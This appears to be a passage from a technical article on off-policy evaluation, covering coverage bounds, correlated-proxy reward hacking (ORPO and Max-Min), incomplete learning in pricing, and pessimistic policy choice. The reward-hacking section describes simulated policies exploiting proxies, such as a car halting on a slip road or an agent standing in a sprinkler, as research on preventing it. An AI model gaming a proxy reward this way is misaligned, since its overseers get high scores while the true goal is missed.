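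| New policy plays | Average features c | Factor √(cᵀM⁻¹c) |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly stronger item | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.1 |
| An even mix of the close match and the hit | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 |
| Only the close match | (1.5, 0) | 106 |

The rival weights (0.2, 0.6) are wrong by only 0.0057 on each logged item. On the close match, they predict 0.3 when the true value is 0.9, an error of 0.6. This is 106 times their error on each logged item, so the linear bound is also tight.

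If each action has its own feature, M is a diagonal matrix of the baseline's shares p, and c lists the new policy's shares q. Then cᵀM⁻¹c equals Σ q²/p, and the linear bound becomes the chi-squared bound. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) describes the linear quantity as a chi-squared divergence restricted to the functions the model can represent. It shows that with N records, the main term in the error of an estimated policy value is at most proportional to √((1 + χ²)/N), where χ² is this restricted divergence.

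*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) extends the connection to problems in which actions affect later states. The measure it uses and the factor √(cᵀM⁻¹c) do not depend on the units of the features, but the minimum-norm prediction does.

A cruder measure, the relative condition number, compares the average squared features of the two policies along each direction and takes the worst ratio. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* notes that it gives an upper limit on the restricted divergence. For the even mix, this limit allows the error to grow 106-fold, although the correct factor is 0.75. The condition number depends on the features of individual items, so it doesn't account for the cancellation between them.

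### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the change of measure to bound how much a new policy improves on the old one. A *proxy* is a reward function that a designer optimises in place of the true one, and it may be written by hand or fitted to data. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that occur under a *base policy*, which corresponds to the baseline. An r-correlated proxy can be wrong by any amount in situations and actions that never occur under the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

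A reward model that is accurate on the base policy's data meets the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the model's average squared error on that data is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. The correlation is defined only if the true reward varies under the base policy. A baseline that always plays (1, 1) has the same expected reward every time, so the correlation is undefined.

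Their theorem covers problems in which actions affect later states. The shares p and q then describe how much time each policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. This distribution is the policy's *occupancy measure*. If one measures both gains over the base policy in standard deviations under that policy, the theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

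To prove this, we scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

For example, suppose r is 0.9 and the new policy improves the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward rises by at least 0.70 standard deviations. If χ² is 16, the lower bound is −0.27, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement. A policy with a negative bound may still improve the true reward. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero. The theorem also requires support, so it cannot justify any policy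 whose improvement depends on something the base policy never does.

The theorem suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues call the resulting algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). A second neural network, the *discriminator*, estimates q/p by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

They tested it in simulated environments. In one, self-driving cars merge onto a motorway, and the proxy is average speed while the true reward is minus the commuting time. Without a penalty, a car learns to stop on the slip road forever, so the motorway traffic moves fast but the cars behind it wait. In the other environments, a policy sets pandemic restrictions under a proxy that omits the political damage they cause, doses insulin under a proxy that prioritizes its price, or waters tomatoes under a proxy that also rewards standing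 in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for each type of penalty at its best strength, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on occupancy (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
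| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty still greatly reduced the true reward. The usual penalty, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policies' action probabilities, prevented this drop but helped little in the pandemic and glucose problems. For example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy takes this drift into account. In a single-step problem such as the streaming slot, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

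The choice between χ² and KL also matters. If the new policy takes an action 100 times as often as the base policy, that action's term is the logarithm of the ratio in KL, about 4.6, and roughly the ratio itself, 100, in χ². In a chatbot experiment, the χ² penalty did slightly better than KL, scoring 16.94 against 16.81, while the base policy scored 16.37.

Laidlaw and colleagues got these results by using the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, which a company could not do. The results are sensitive to this choice. In the traffic problem, reducing the best χ² penalty to a quarter of its strength lowered the true reward from −1.15 to −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as having no penalty.

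### Guarding against every reward with the same correlation

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), Liu, Sun and Zheng criticise ORPO for relying on one fixed proxy and giving only a weak worst-case guarantee. They also found that the original implementation trained its discriminator too little, so ORPO's policies still entered situations that the base policy never visited.

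Their alternative, Max-Min, considers every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and chooses the policy whose lowest value over this set is highest. This is a form of pessimism. On the standardised scale, each such reward function is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some function that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The change from p to q has total size √χ². A part of it equal to the proxy gain g lies along the proxy, and only the rest can count against the policy through the unknown function. Hence

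worst true gain = r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

In the earlier example, with r = 0.9, g = 1.5 and χ² = 4, the formula gives 0.77, a modest improvement on the 0.70 from ORPO's theorem. Like the theorem, the formula applies only where the base policy has support. Outside that support, as Liu and colleagues point out, the reward can be arbitrarily bad.

Rerunning the environments gave larger differences, but those figures are not directly comparable with the ones above. Worst gains are measured in standard deviations and exclude situations that the base policy never visited.

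| Environment | True reward: base | ORPO | Max-Min | Worst gain: ORPO | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Max-Min had the better worst case in every environment. Worst-case values as large as ORPO's can come only from an enormous χ², which means its policies spent time where the base policy very rarely goes. Training ORPO's discriminator for longer improved its worst case in all four environments, so some of the original weakness came from how it estimated q/p. On the true reward, ORPO did better than Max-Min with traffic and tomatoes but worse with the pandemic, where it fell below the base policy. Every worst gain in the table is negative, so neither method guaranteed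 an improvement over the base policy.

Liu and colleagues did obtain a guarantee with a second version of their method, which assumes that the true reward is linear in known features with nonnegative weights. Across such rewards, the worst gain was +0.20 for traffic and +0.65 for the pandemic. When they evaluated the same policies using the true reward's features, some of which the training had left out, the worst gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee therefore depended on having the right list of features. Like the linear bound, the method also has to invert the matrix of average feature products. Liu and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of discarding the matrix's smallest eigenvalues, because the corresponding directions can determine the worst case.

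Max-Min still requires a value for r. Of the nine values Liu and colleagues tried for traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a higher true reward than the base policy. They chose 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case result, which can be computed without true rewards. By the same rule they chose 0.9 for glucose, although 0.8 led to a much better true reward (−33.3 thousand against −48.2 thousand). Liu and colleagues also suggest estimating r from a sample of the base policy's actions whose true rewards are known. A streaming service could do this with its log, but noise in individual rewards would make the measured correlation too low and the resulting guarantee more conservative than necessary.

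## Why acting on the estimate may not correct it

A company that acts on its reward model adds a record to its log with every choice, but the new records may never correct the model's errors. This is because the model's estimate determines which action the company takes, and that action determines what the company can learn from the next record.

In the example with two features, the baseline's item (1, 1) earns 0.8, and the minimum-norm fit predicts 0.6 for each of the two untried items. Suppose the company now follows a *greedy* rule, which always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. It chooses (1, 1), earns about 0.8 and refits the model. The new record matches the old ones, so the fit stays at (0.4, 0.4) and the company chooses (1, 1) again. It never learns that the close match, with features (1.5, 0), earns 0.9. The regret is 0.1 per visit, or 100,000 lost plays in a million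 visits.

A worse estimate would have led to a better outcome. A company that believed the rival weights (0.2, 0.6) would expect 0.9 from the unrelated hit, with features (0, 1.5), but would earn only 0.3 from playing it. It would then learn that θ₂ = 0.2, infer from the old records that θ₁ = 0.6, and switch to the close match. Multiplying the popularity scores by ten would also help, because the minimum-norm prediction for the hit would rise to 1.19 and the greedy company would try it. A company that overestimates an untried action will try it and discover the error, but an underestimate persists because the company never tries the action.

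### Incomplete learning in pricing

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in the setting of a shop that sees how many customers buy at the price it charges and has to guess how many would buy at other prices. In 1974, Michael Rothschild treated each possible price as a slot machine with an unknown average payout. His seller followed the policy with the highest expected profit over time given its initial beliefs, rather than the highest immediate profit, so it experimented whenever that seemed worth the lost profit. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) recounts that such a seller tries the other prices a finite number of times and then settles on one, which may not be the best. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. Rothschild's seller chose from a finite list of prices, but Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that the same thing can happen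 when the seller can charge any price in a range.

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example in which a seller knows that the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, but doesn't know which.

| | If the chance is 1.4 − 0.9p | If the chance is 0.8 − 0.3p |
|---|---|---|
| Best price | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Expected revenue per customer at the best price | 0.544 | 0.533 |
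| Chance of a sale at price 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected revenue per customer at price 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the seller gives the second formula a probability of two thirds. The probability-weighted average of the two formulas is 1 − 0.5p, so the expected revenue is p(1 − 0.5p), which is highest at p = 1. At that price both formulas give the same chance of a sale, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's belief. The seller keeps charging 1 and loses 8% of the possible revenue if the first formula is true, or 6% if the second is.

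Sellers who don't start at exactly two thirds can also fall into this trap. Harrison and colleagues later proved this for a seller who always maximises the expected revenue from the next customer. Under mild conditions, the price converges either to the truly best price or to the one price at which the seller learns nothing, and each outcome has a positive probability (summarised in Keskin and Zeevi, 2014, *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*).

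The same thing happens with least squares. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2016) simulates an electric utility that pays 1,000 customers to use less power at peak times. Every day the utility fits a straight line to past responses and offers the payment that would be best if the line were right. Over 10,000 days the payment settles well away from the best level, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of days.

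### Self-confirming beliefs and the Lucas critique

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines its title term as a situation in a game where each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in actual play. Their beliefs about what would happen under other play can still be wrong, because they never see anything that contradicts them. The company that keeps playing (1, 1) is in the same position. It correctly believes that this item earns 0.8, but wrongly believes that the close match would earn 0.6.

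Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, compare this with the economist Robert Lucas's more famous warning that a relationship estimated under one government policy may no longer hold under another. In their example, a peasant can eat some seed corn, worth 1 unit, or plant it and harvest 4. A dictator takes the whole harvest in wartime and 1 unit in peacetime, and war comes half the time. The peasant expects to keep 1.5 units on average, so planting is worthwhile. An econometrician sees that the high tax brings in 4 units and the low tax only 1, and recommends taking the whole harvest every year. The peasant then stops planting and revenue falls to zero. The dictator now has evidence that the advice was wrong and can return to the old policy.

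If a false belief instead prevents a good policy, no such evidence appears. Fudenberg and Levine imagine two countries that grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts everything into the other. In the data, a country without monopolies therefore gets no investment and a welfare of 0, while a country with them gets 3 or more. If both refused at the same time, the investor would still invest in both, and each would have a welfare of 4. The data contain some variation in policy, but it only makes the false belief that investment requires monopolies look better supported.

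Experiments suggest that people lose a lot of money through untested beliefs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Researchers have paid most attention to the second players, who knowingly give up money by rejecting low offers. According to Fudenberg and Levine, the first players lost three to five times as much by not knowing which other offers the second players would have accepted. Participants typically play only about ten rounds, which is too few for much experimenting.

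Fudenberg and Levine doubt that real firms get stuck at bad prices in the same way. Firms and their rivals constantly make small price changes, and inflation keeps shifting real prices. A firm should therefore learn whether a slightly higher or lower price would be more profitable, and move step by step to at least a local optimum. The argument depends on the small changes continuing long enough.

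### A learner that keeps adjusting

When the changes come only from the learner's own adjustments, they can die away too soon. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a decision maker who chooses a number x in each period, such as an amount of advertising, and observes an outcome

y = α + βx + ε

where ε is normally distributed noise with variance 1. The decision maker does not know the intercept α or the slope β, but knows that the formula is right, starts with a normal prior that rules out no values, and updates it correctly by Bayes' rule. In the terms of the linear reward model, the feature vector is (1, x). If x never changes, the data determine only the sum α + βx.

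The *slope precision* V, which is 1 divided by the variance of the current belief about β, measures how much the decision maker knows about the slope. Each new observation raises it by

A/(A + 1) × (x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of past actions and A is the number of observations so far, with the prior counted as some number of extra ones. Repeating the average action adds nothing. Kaji and colleagues prove that the belief converges to the true α and β exactly when V grows without limit, apart from events of probability zero.

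Whether V grows without limit depends on how fast the gap x − x̄ shrinks. A firm that alternates between 4 and 6 adds about 1 to V each period, so after 10,000 periods it knows the slope to within about 0.01. If the gap in period t is 1/t, the observations can never add more than about 1.64 to V in total, because that is the sum of 1/t² over all t. If the gap is 1/√t, the total grows without limit, but it is only about 10 after 10,000 periods.

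In their advertising example, a firm can fail to learn how much advertising raises revenue. Advertising of x costs x²/2, so a firm that believes revenue is a + bx expects a profit of a + bx − x²/2 and sets x = b. Suppose the true intercept α and slope β are both 10, but the firm believes they are 35 and 5. It sets x = 5, where expected revenue is 60 under both the true values and the firm's estimates, so the results give it no reason to revise its beliefs.

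| Advertising | Sales the firm expects | True expected sales | Profit the firm expects | True expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 85 | 110 | 35 | 60 |

The firm advertises 5, expects sales of 60 and on average gets them. It thinks doubling its advertising would reduce profit by 12.5, but doing so would actually raise profit by 12.5. The firm overestimates its baseline sales and underestimates the effect of advertising. Economists call this a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, an idea Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016, in which the action is best given the belief and no other belief fits the data from that action better. In the example, every pair with a = 10 + 10b − b² is such an equilibrium, including the true one, (10, 10).

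If the firm knew the true average sales at any two levels of advertising, it could work out both numbers. Its advertising does change a little every period, because its estimate of the slope changes, but Kaji and colleagues show why this isn't enough. When the gap between x and its average is small, an observation contains little information about the slope, so the estimate changes only by about ε/V times the gap. The next action changes by the same amount, so the new gap is about (1 + ε/V) times the old one. A gap that grows or shrinks by random percentages tends towards zero. For example, growing by 50% and then shrinking by 50% leaves 75% of the original. As V increases, the percentages get smaller and the gap shrinks more slowly, which gives the firm more time to learn. Kaji and colleagues prove that the gap still shrinks fast enough to keep V finite.

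#### When this happens

Let h(a, b) be the action that the rule would choose if the decision maker were certain of a and b. The theorem requires the rule to respond smoothly to beliefs when they are close to certainty, and to satisfy the *transversality condition*

h_b ≠ h × h_a

where h_a and h_b are the rates at which the action changes with a and with b. To see what this means, suppose b rises slightly and a falls by h times as much. The predicted outcome at the current action stays the same, so data from that action cannot show whether the change was right. The condition says that the action changes anyway. In the advertising example h is simply b, so h_a is 0, h_b is 1 and the condition holds.

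A rule that always aims at a target outcome y* violates the condition. It chooses x = (y* − a)/b, so x does not move when a change in belief leaves the predicted outcome on target. Kaji and colleagues show that a decision maker who aims at a target of zero can learn both parameters with probability close to one. A more responsive rule can produce less variation, because responding to changes in belief that the data cannot check multiplies the gap by random percentages and so shrinks it. Violating the condition does not guarantee learning, however. A rule that ignores beliefs and never changes x also violates it, and its data reveal nothing about the slope.

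Where both conditions hold, complete learning has probability zero, and for almost every true (α, β) the estimated slope converges to a wrong value with probability one. For the advertiser, this covers every case except a slope exactly equal to one of the limits on x. The firm could work this out beforehand, and would then be certain that its estimate of the slope will end up wrong. The result also holds for a central bank that treats its current estimates as certain, so caution does not explain it. Kaji and colleagues mention automated bidding and pricing as natural examples, including AI agents instructed to maximise each period's payoff.

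The theorem does not give the size of the error in the slope. An error of e costs the advertiser e²/2 per period, so an error of 5 costs 12.5 but an error of 0.5 costs 0.125. A second theorem shows that a firm can stay near an equilibrium such as (35, 5) with probability as close to one as desired, but only if it begins near that belief and is already fairly sure of it. Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 advertisers who shared a vague prior centred on the truth and differed only in the random noise in their sales. After 5,000 periods their slope estimates had nearly stopped moving, and 56% of them overestimated the intercept while 44% underestimated it.

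### Why patience does not restore learning

The advertiser above considers only the current period's profit. A firm that cares about the future has a reason to experiment, since it can use what it learns for years. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, ask whether this is enough to correct the firm's estimate. Their firm follows the best possible policy given its prior and *discount factor* δ. If δ is 0.99, next period's profit counts for 99% as much as profit now.

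A rough calculation for the advertiser shows how the value of experimenting runs out. Moving x a small distance D from its usual level reduces this period's profit by D²/2. It raises slope precision from V to about V + D², which lowers the variance of the slope by about D²/V², and the expected profit in each later period rises by half of that. With discounting, the total benefit is

D²/(2V²) × δ/(1 − δ)

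This exceeds the cost only if V is below √(δ/(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.99 the limit is about 10, so experiments stop being worthwhile once the standard deviation of the slope has fallen to about 0.32. With δ = 0.9999 the limit is about 100, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1. A more patient firm learns more, but for any δ below 1 it eventually stops deliberately experimenting.

The full proof is harder because the best policy may jump between actions instead of responding smoothly to beliefs. Kaji and colleagues show that near the states that matter, any best policy stays close to a smooth rule. The distance is at most proportional to the square of the current gap plus the remaining uncertainty about the average outcome, which is too small to stop the gap from shrinking. Both earlier results then hold for every discount factor below one. So in the cases the theorem covers, a policy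 with a positive chance of complete learning is not the best policy for any firm with such a discount factor.

In their simulations, priors that were only moderately wrong led to sizeable errors. With a true slope of 1, advertisers who began with an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 ended with a median estimate of 0.53. Those who began at 1.5 ended at 1.36. However, these advertisers were very impatient. Their δ was 0.6, so profit ten periods ahead counted for less than 1% of its value, and by the rough calculation above, experiments were not worthwhile for them even at the start. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how large a patient advertiser's errors would be.

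### Rules that explore

A learner can avoid the trap if its rule is designed to create variation. In the streaming example, an optimistic company that knows only that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1 would try one of the two untried items, because either could earn as much as 1. A modest number of plays of either item would be enough to estimate both weights well. Some algorithms explore this way while limiting how far total reward can fall below the baseline's.

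In pricing, small changes to the greedy rule are enough. Harrison and colleagues modify it in two ways to avoid the price at which the seller learns nothing, and prove that the total expected loss then stays below a fixed number however many customers arrive. Khezeli and Bitar add to every second payment a small offset that shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4). The squared offsets shrink like 1/√t, so their sum grows without limit and the utility learns the true line. Each offset is also a deliberate pricing error, and the resulting loss is proportional to the same sum, which is of order √T after T days. The total regret is at most of order √T log T, so the average loss per day tends to zero.

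Knowing the baseline accurately reduces the regret from exploring. Keskin and Zeevi consider a bank that has long charged one interest rate and knows the demand at that rate. Over T customers, the bank's regret can grow as slowly as log T, whereas without this knowledge it would grow at least like √T. For a million customers, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, although the constants also matter. The bank has only the slope left to estimate, and it learns about the slope whenever it charges any other rate. It still has to avoid settling at the old rate in the mistaken belief that it is best.

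These successes are consistent with the results about patient firms. *Thompson sampling* draws a parameter at random from the current belief and takes the best action for that parameter. Researchers usually judge exploring algorithms like this one by whether regret grows more slowly than the number of periods, which Kaji and colleagues prove in Part II is equivalent to achieving the best possible average payoff over an unlimited future. A large one-time loss in the early years does not affect that average, but it matters to a firm that discounts the future, so the firm may reasonably prefer a policy that never learns the exact slope.

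### When varied contexts are enough

Sometimes circumstances vary enough that the greedy rule learns without deliberate exploration. In Khezeli and Bitar's model, the best payment to customers depends on the wholesale price of electricity. If that price changes by at least some fixed amount every day, the payments change too, and regret grows no faster than log²T without offsets. They call this "costless exploration".

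The same can happen on the streaming service. Suppose the features of the baseline's item vary from day to day by 0.1 either way along the direction (1, −1). The greedy company switches to the close match once its estimate of θ₁ exceeds 0.533, because 1.5θ₁ is then more than 0.8. The true θ₁ is 0.6. If the reward is whether the visitor plays the item, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.03 after 10,000 visits, so the company would very probably have switched by then.

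Several theorems make this precise. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) shows that with two actions, each with its own weights, and visitors whose features vary enough in every direction, the greedy rule's regret grows like log T, the slowest rate any algorithm can achieve in general. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (2018) shows that small random disturbances to the features can provide enough variation, even if an adversary chooses the features first. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that the greedy rule's average regret then grows almost as slowly as that of the best possible algorithm for the same problem. *Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits with Diverse Contexts* (2020) finds that total regret can even stay bounded under a strong enough condition on the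 variety of contexts.

If each action has its own weights, the company learns nothing about an action it never takes, even if its visitors are varied. For that case, the smoothed analysis assumes that the greedy rule starts with a small set of data on every action, accurate enough that the rule will usually choose an action when that action is best.

Even with shared weights, differences among visitors can correct the estimate only if they change the features of the actions the company chooses. Suppose the true weights are still 0.4 for a favourite genre, 0.1 for novelty and 0.2 for a length of over an hour, but all the long items are old and every visitor can have a new, short item in a favourite genre. The log has no long items, so the fit gives length a weight of 0. It predicts 0.4 for a long item in the favourite genre, which would actually earn 0.6, and 0.5 for the new, short one. The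 greedy company would therefore never choose a long item, however much its visitors differed.

### Outside data and forced trials

Kaji and colleagues exclude variation of this kind. Their model has one fixed intercept, one fixed slope, normal noise and no competitors, and all the data come from the decision maker's own choices. They acknowledge that outside data, required experiments, competitors' actions or natural variation could change the conclusion. Fudenberg and Levine point out that if customers' behaviour shifted from time to time, old records would lose their value and it could be worth experimenting indefinitely. Kaji and colleagues' theorems also do not cover decisions with several features, but Keskin and Zeevi's extension to a seller with many products shows that the need for variation is stricter there, since the list of prices has to vary in every direction.

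Even a brief forced trial, like the one the London Underground strike imposed on commuters, can have a large effect. Suppose something similar makes the advertiser with the belief (35, 5) spend 10 for one period. It expects sales of 85 and gets about 110, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 1. If it knows its average sales at a spending level of 5 well and its belief about the slope has a standard deviation of 0.5, Bayes' rule moves its estimate of the slope from 5 to about 9.3. It then chooses to spend about 9.3, far from its past average, so the next observation is informative too. If its belief about the slope had a standard deviation of 0.05, the same trial would move the estimate only to about 5.3, and the firm would need many more such periods before its estimate came close to 10.

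## Choosing a policy from fixed records

Deliberate exploration and forced trials add new kinds of records to the log. If the company can't run a trial before choosing a policy, it has to compare policies using the records it already has. Every method of comparison assigns some value to the actions missing from the log, even if only by leaving them out of a sum, which counts them as zero.

### Reweighting the log

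One method needs no reward model. Suppose the baseline picks items at random and the log includes the probability with which it picked each one, called the *propensity*. *Inverse propensity weighting* multiplies each logged reward by the weight

w = (new policy's probability of the logged action) / (baseline's probability of it)

and averages the results. Actions that the new policy would take more often than the baseline count for more, and the others count for less. For example:

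| | Playlist | Podcast | Audiobook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| New policy's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A playlist record has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a podcast record has weight 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. If the new policy showed only these two items, the estimate would be unbiased for any reward function, meaning that its errors would average to zero over many logs.

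The new policy also shows audiobooks, and the log has no audiobook records to reweight. The policy's true value is 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.47, but the estimate averages 0.35. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the shortfall always equals the expected reward from actions the baseline never takes, because the method in effect gives each of these actions a reward of 0.

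A guess of 0 can be too low or too high, depending on how the company scores visits. Suppose it records 0 for a play and −1 for no play, which carries the same information. The policy's true value is now −0.53 and the estimate averages −0.45, so the error has changed sign. A policy that showed only audiobooks would get an estimate of 0, the best possible score, even if no visitor played one.

### A loss that survives unlimited data

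Sachdeva and colleagues define the *support divergence* of a new policy as the average probability it gives to actions that the baseline never takes in the same context. In the example it is 0.2. Their main theorem concerns a company that picks the policy with the highest weighted estimate from a set that includes the baseline. For some reward functions, even with unlimited data, the policy it picks can fall short of the best one by at least

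(highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) × (largest support divergence in the set)

The proof constructs such a reward function for rewards between 0 and 1. Every action the baseline takes earns 0, and every other action earns 1. All the estimates are then 0, so the company may keep the baseline and earn nothing, while a policy with support divergence D would earn D. This construction requires rewards that are never negative. If rewards are never positive, one can instead give the baseline's actions the highest reward and the others the lowest.

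The second case is more dangerous because the company can end up with a policy much worse than the baseline. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one is worth −0.7. If the bad policy has a support divergence of 0.6 or more, the company may choose it no matter how much data it has. Suppose 60% of the bad policy's choices are missing from the log and earn −1 each. They contribute −0.6 to its value, and the remaining choices contribute −0.1. The weighted estimate includes only the −0.1, so the bad policy appears to tie with the good one, and more records would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

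Large weights cause a different problem. If the baseline shows an item on 1% of visits and the new policy always shows it, each record of that item has a weight of 100, so a few records with high rewards by chance can distort the estimate. More data reduces this error, and so does capping the weights, though capping adds some bias. Neither helps estimate the reward of an action that has no records.

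### Three remedies

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with the missing actions.

The company can *restrict the actions* by forbidding any that the baseline never takes in that context and rescaling the remaining probabilities. The new policy in the example would then show playlists on 62.5% of visits and podcasts on 37.5%. This removes the bias, but the policy can never show a visitor an audiobook that the baseline would never show them, even if many similar visitors enjoyed it. The service also has to compute the old policy's probabilities for every new visitor and, after several updates, those of every earlier policy.

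The company can *extrapolate the rewards* by filling in a guess for each missing action. The bias is then the average error of the guesses. A conservative guess is the lowest possible reward, which gives the same estimate as plain weighting when that reward is 0. The company can also use the prediction of a regression model, such as the linear one. The widely used *doubly robust* estimator does this too. It starts from the model's prediction for every action and corrects it using the weighted errors on logged actions, so the prediction stays uncorrected for an action without records.

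Finally, it can *restrict the policies*, allowing missing actions but limiting their total probability. The company can find this probability from the weights, because it is the amount by which their average falls short of 1. In the example, 80% of records have a weight of 0.625 and 20% have a weight of 1.5, so the average is 0.8 and the shortfall, called the support divergence, is 0.2. Adding a constant k to every logged reward raises a policy's estimate by k times its average weight. A policy therefore loses k for each unit of probability it puts on missing actions, and a larger k keeps the company's choice closer to the log.

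To choose k without a preset risk limit, the company again needs to guess the missing rewards. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest a method called MinSup, which uses the rewards of the rarest actions the baseline took in place of the rewards of actions it never took.

They tested the remedies on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. An action is a guess at the class, and a correct guess earns 1. The baseline came from a briefly trained neural network that classified 57.43% of test images correctly. They set every probability below 1% to zero, and made the baseline more and more decisive so that more actions disappeared from the log. The table gives the percentage of test images that policy restriction classified correctly, for three ways of choosing k. (The paper labels these figures error rates, but its best possible choice of k has the highest ones, so they must be accuracies.)

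| Actions missing from the log | k chosen with the true rewards | k chosen by MinSup | k chosen by assuming the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| 60% | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 69% | 86.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| 77% | 85.3 | 85.3 | 84.1 |
| 81% | 85.2 | 84.7 | 83.5 |

On a second data set, built from credit-card records and with eight actions, the average reward under MinSup fell only from 0.793 with no actions missing to 0.759 with 80% missing. The baseline network's average reward was 0.71.

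They plotted the results for the other remedies but did not give exact scores. Restricting the actions did poorly on both data sets and gained least from additional records, probably because it often ruled out the best action. Regression tended to beat filling in the lowest reward, and the doubly robust estimator did about as well as policy restriction. But when they hid some of the input features from the regression model, every method that relied on it got much worse, while policy restriction was unaffected. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 badly damaged plain weighting but not policy restriction. They recommend policy restriction for most practical uses.

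Two features of the image test make it easier than the streaming problem. The missing actions were the guesses to which a partly trained network gave the lowest probability, so most of them were wrong. Also, a class that was missing for one photograph was almost certainly present for others, and the new network could learn from those. The streaming log, by contrast, contains no items longer than an hour. Limiting the probability of such items reduces the possible damage but doesn't show whether they are good. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deficient Support Using Side Information* proposes two more estimators for logs with missing actions, which use additional information.

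### Pessimism

Filling in the lowest possible reward ignores anything the log implies about an untried action. *Pessimism* is a more careful version of the same idea and has three steps:

1. Use the log to construct a confidence set, the set of parameters that the data have not ruled out at a stated probability.
2. For each policy, find its lowest value under any parameter in this set.
3. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

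Pessimism also protects against lucky streaks. Suppose the log contains one item that averaged a reward of 0.5 over 10,000 visits and 1,000 items that were each shown four times and have a true expected reward of 0.3. The chance that all four visitors play a given item is 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so about eight of the 1,000 will have a perfect record, and a company that picks the highest average will choose one of them. With confidence intervals that hold for all the items at once with 95% probability, the lower limit is about 0.07 for an item with a perfect record and about 0.48 for the item with 10,000 visits, so a pessimistic company chooses the latter.

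Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, prove the main guarantee in a few lines. Let V(π) be the true value of policy π and L(π) its lowest value over the confidence set, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest L. If the set contains the true parameter, L(π) is never above V(π). For any other policy π,

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π) − L(π̂) ≤ V(π) − L(π)

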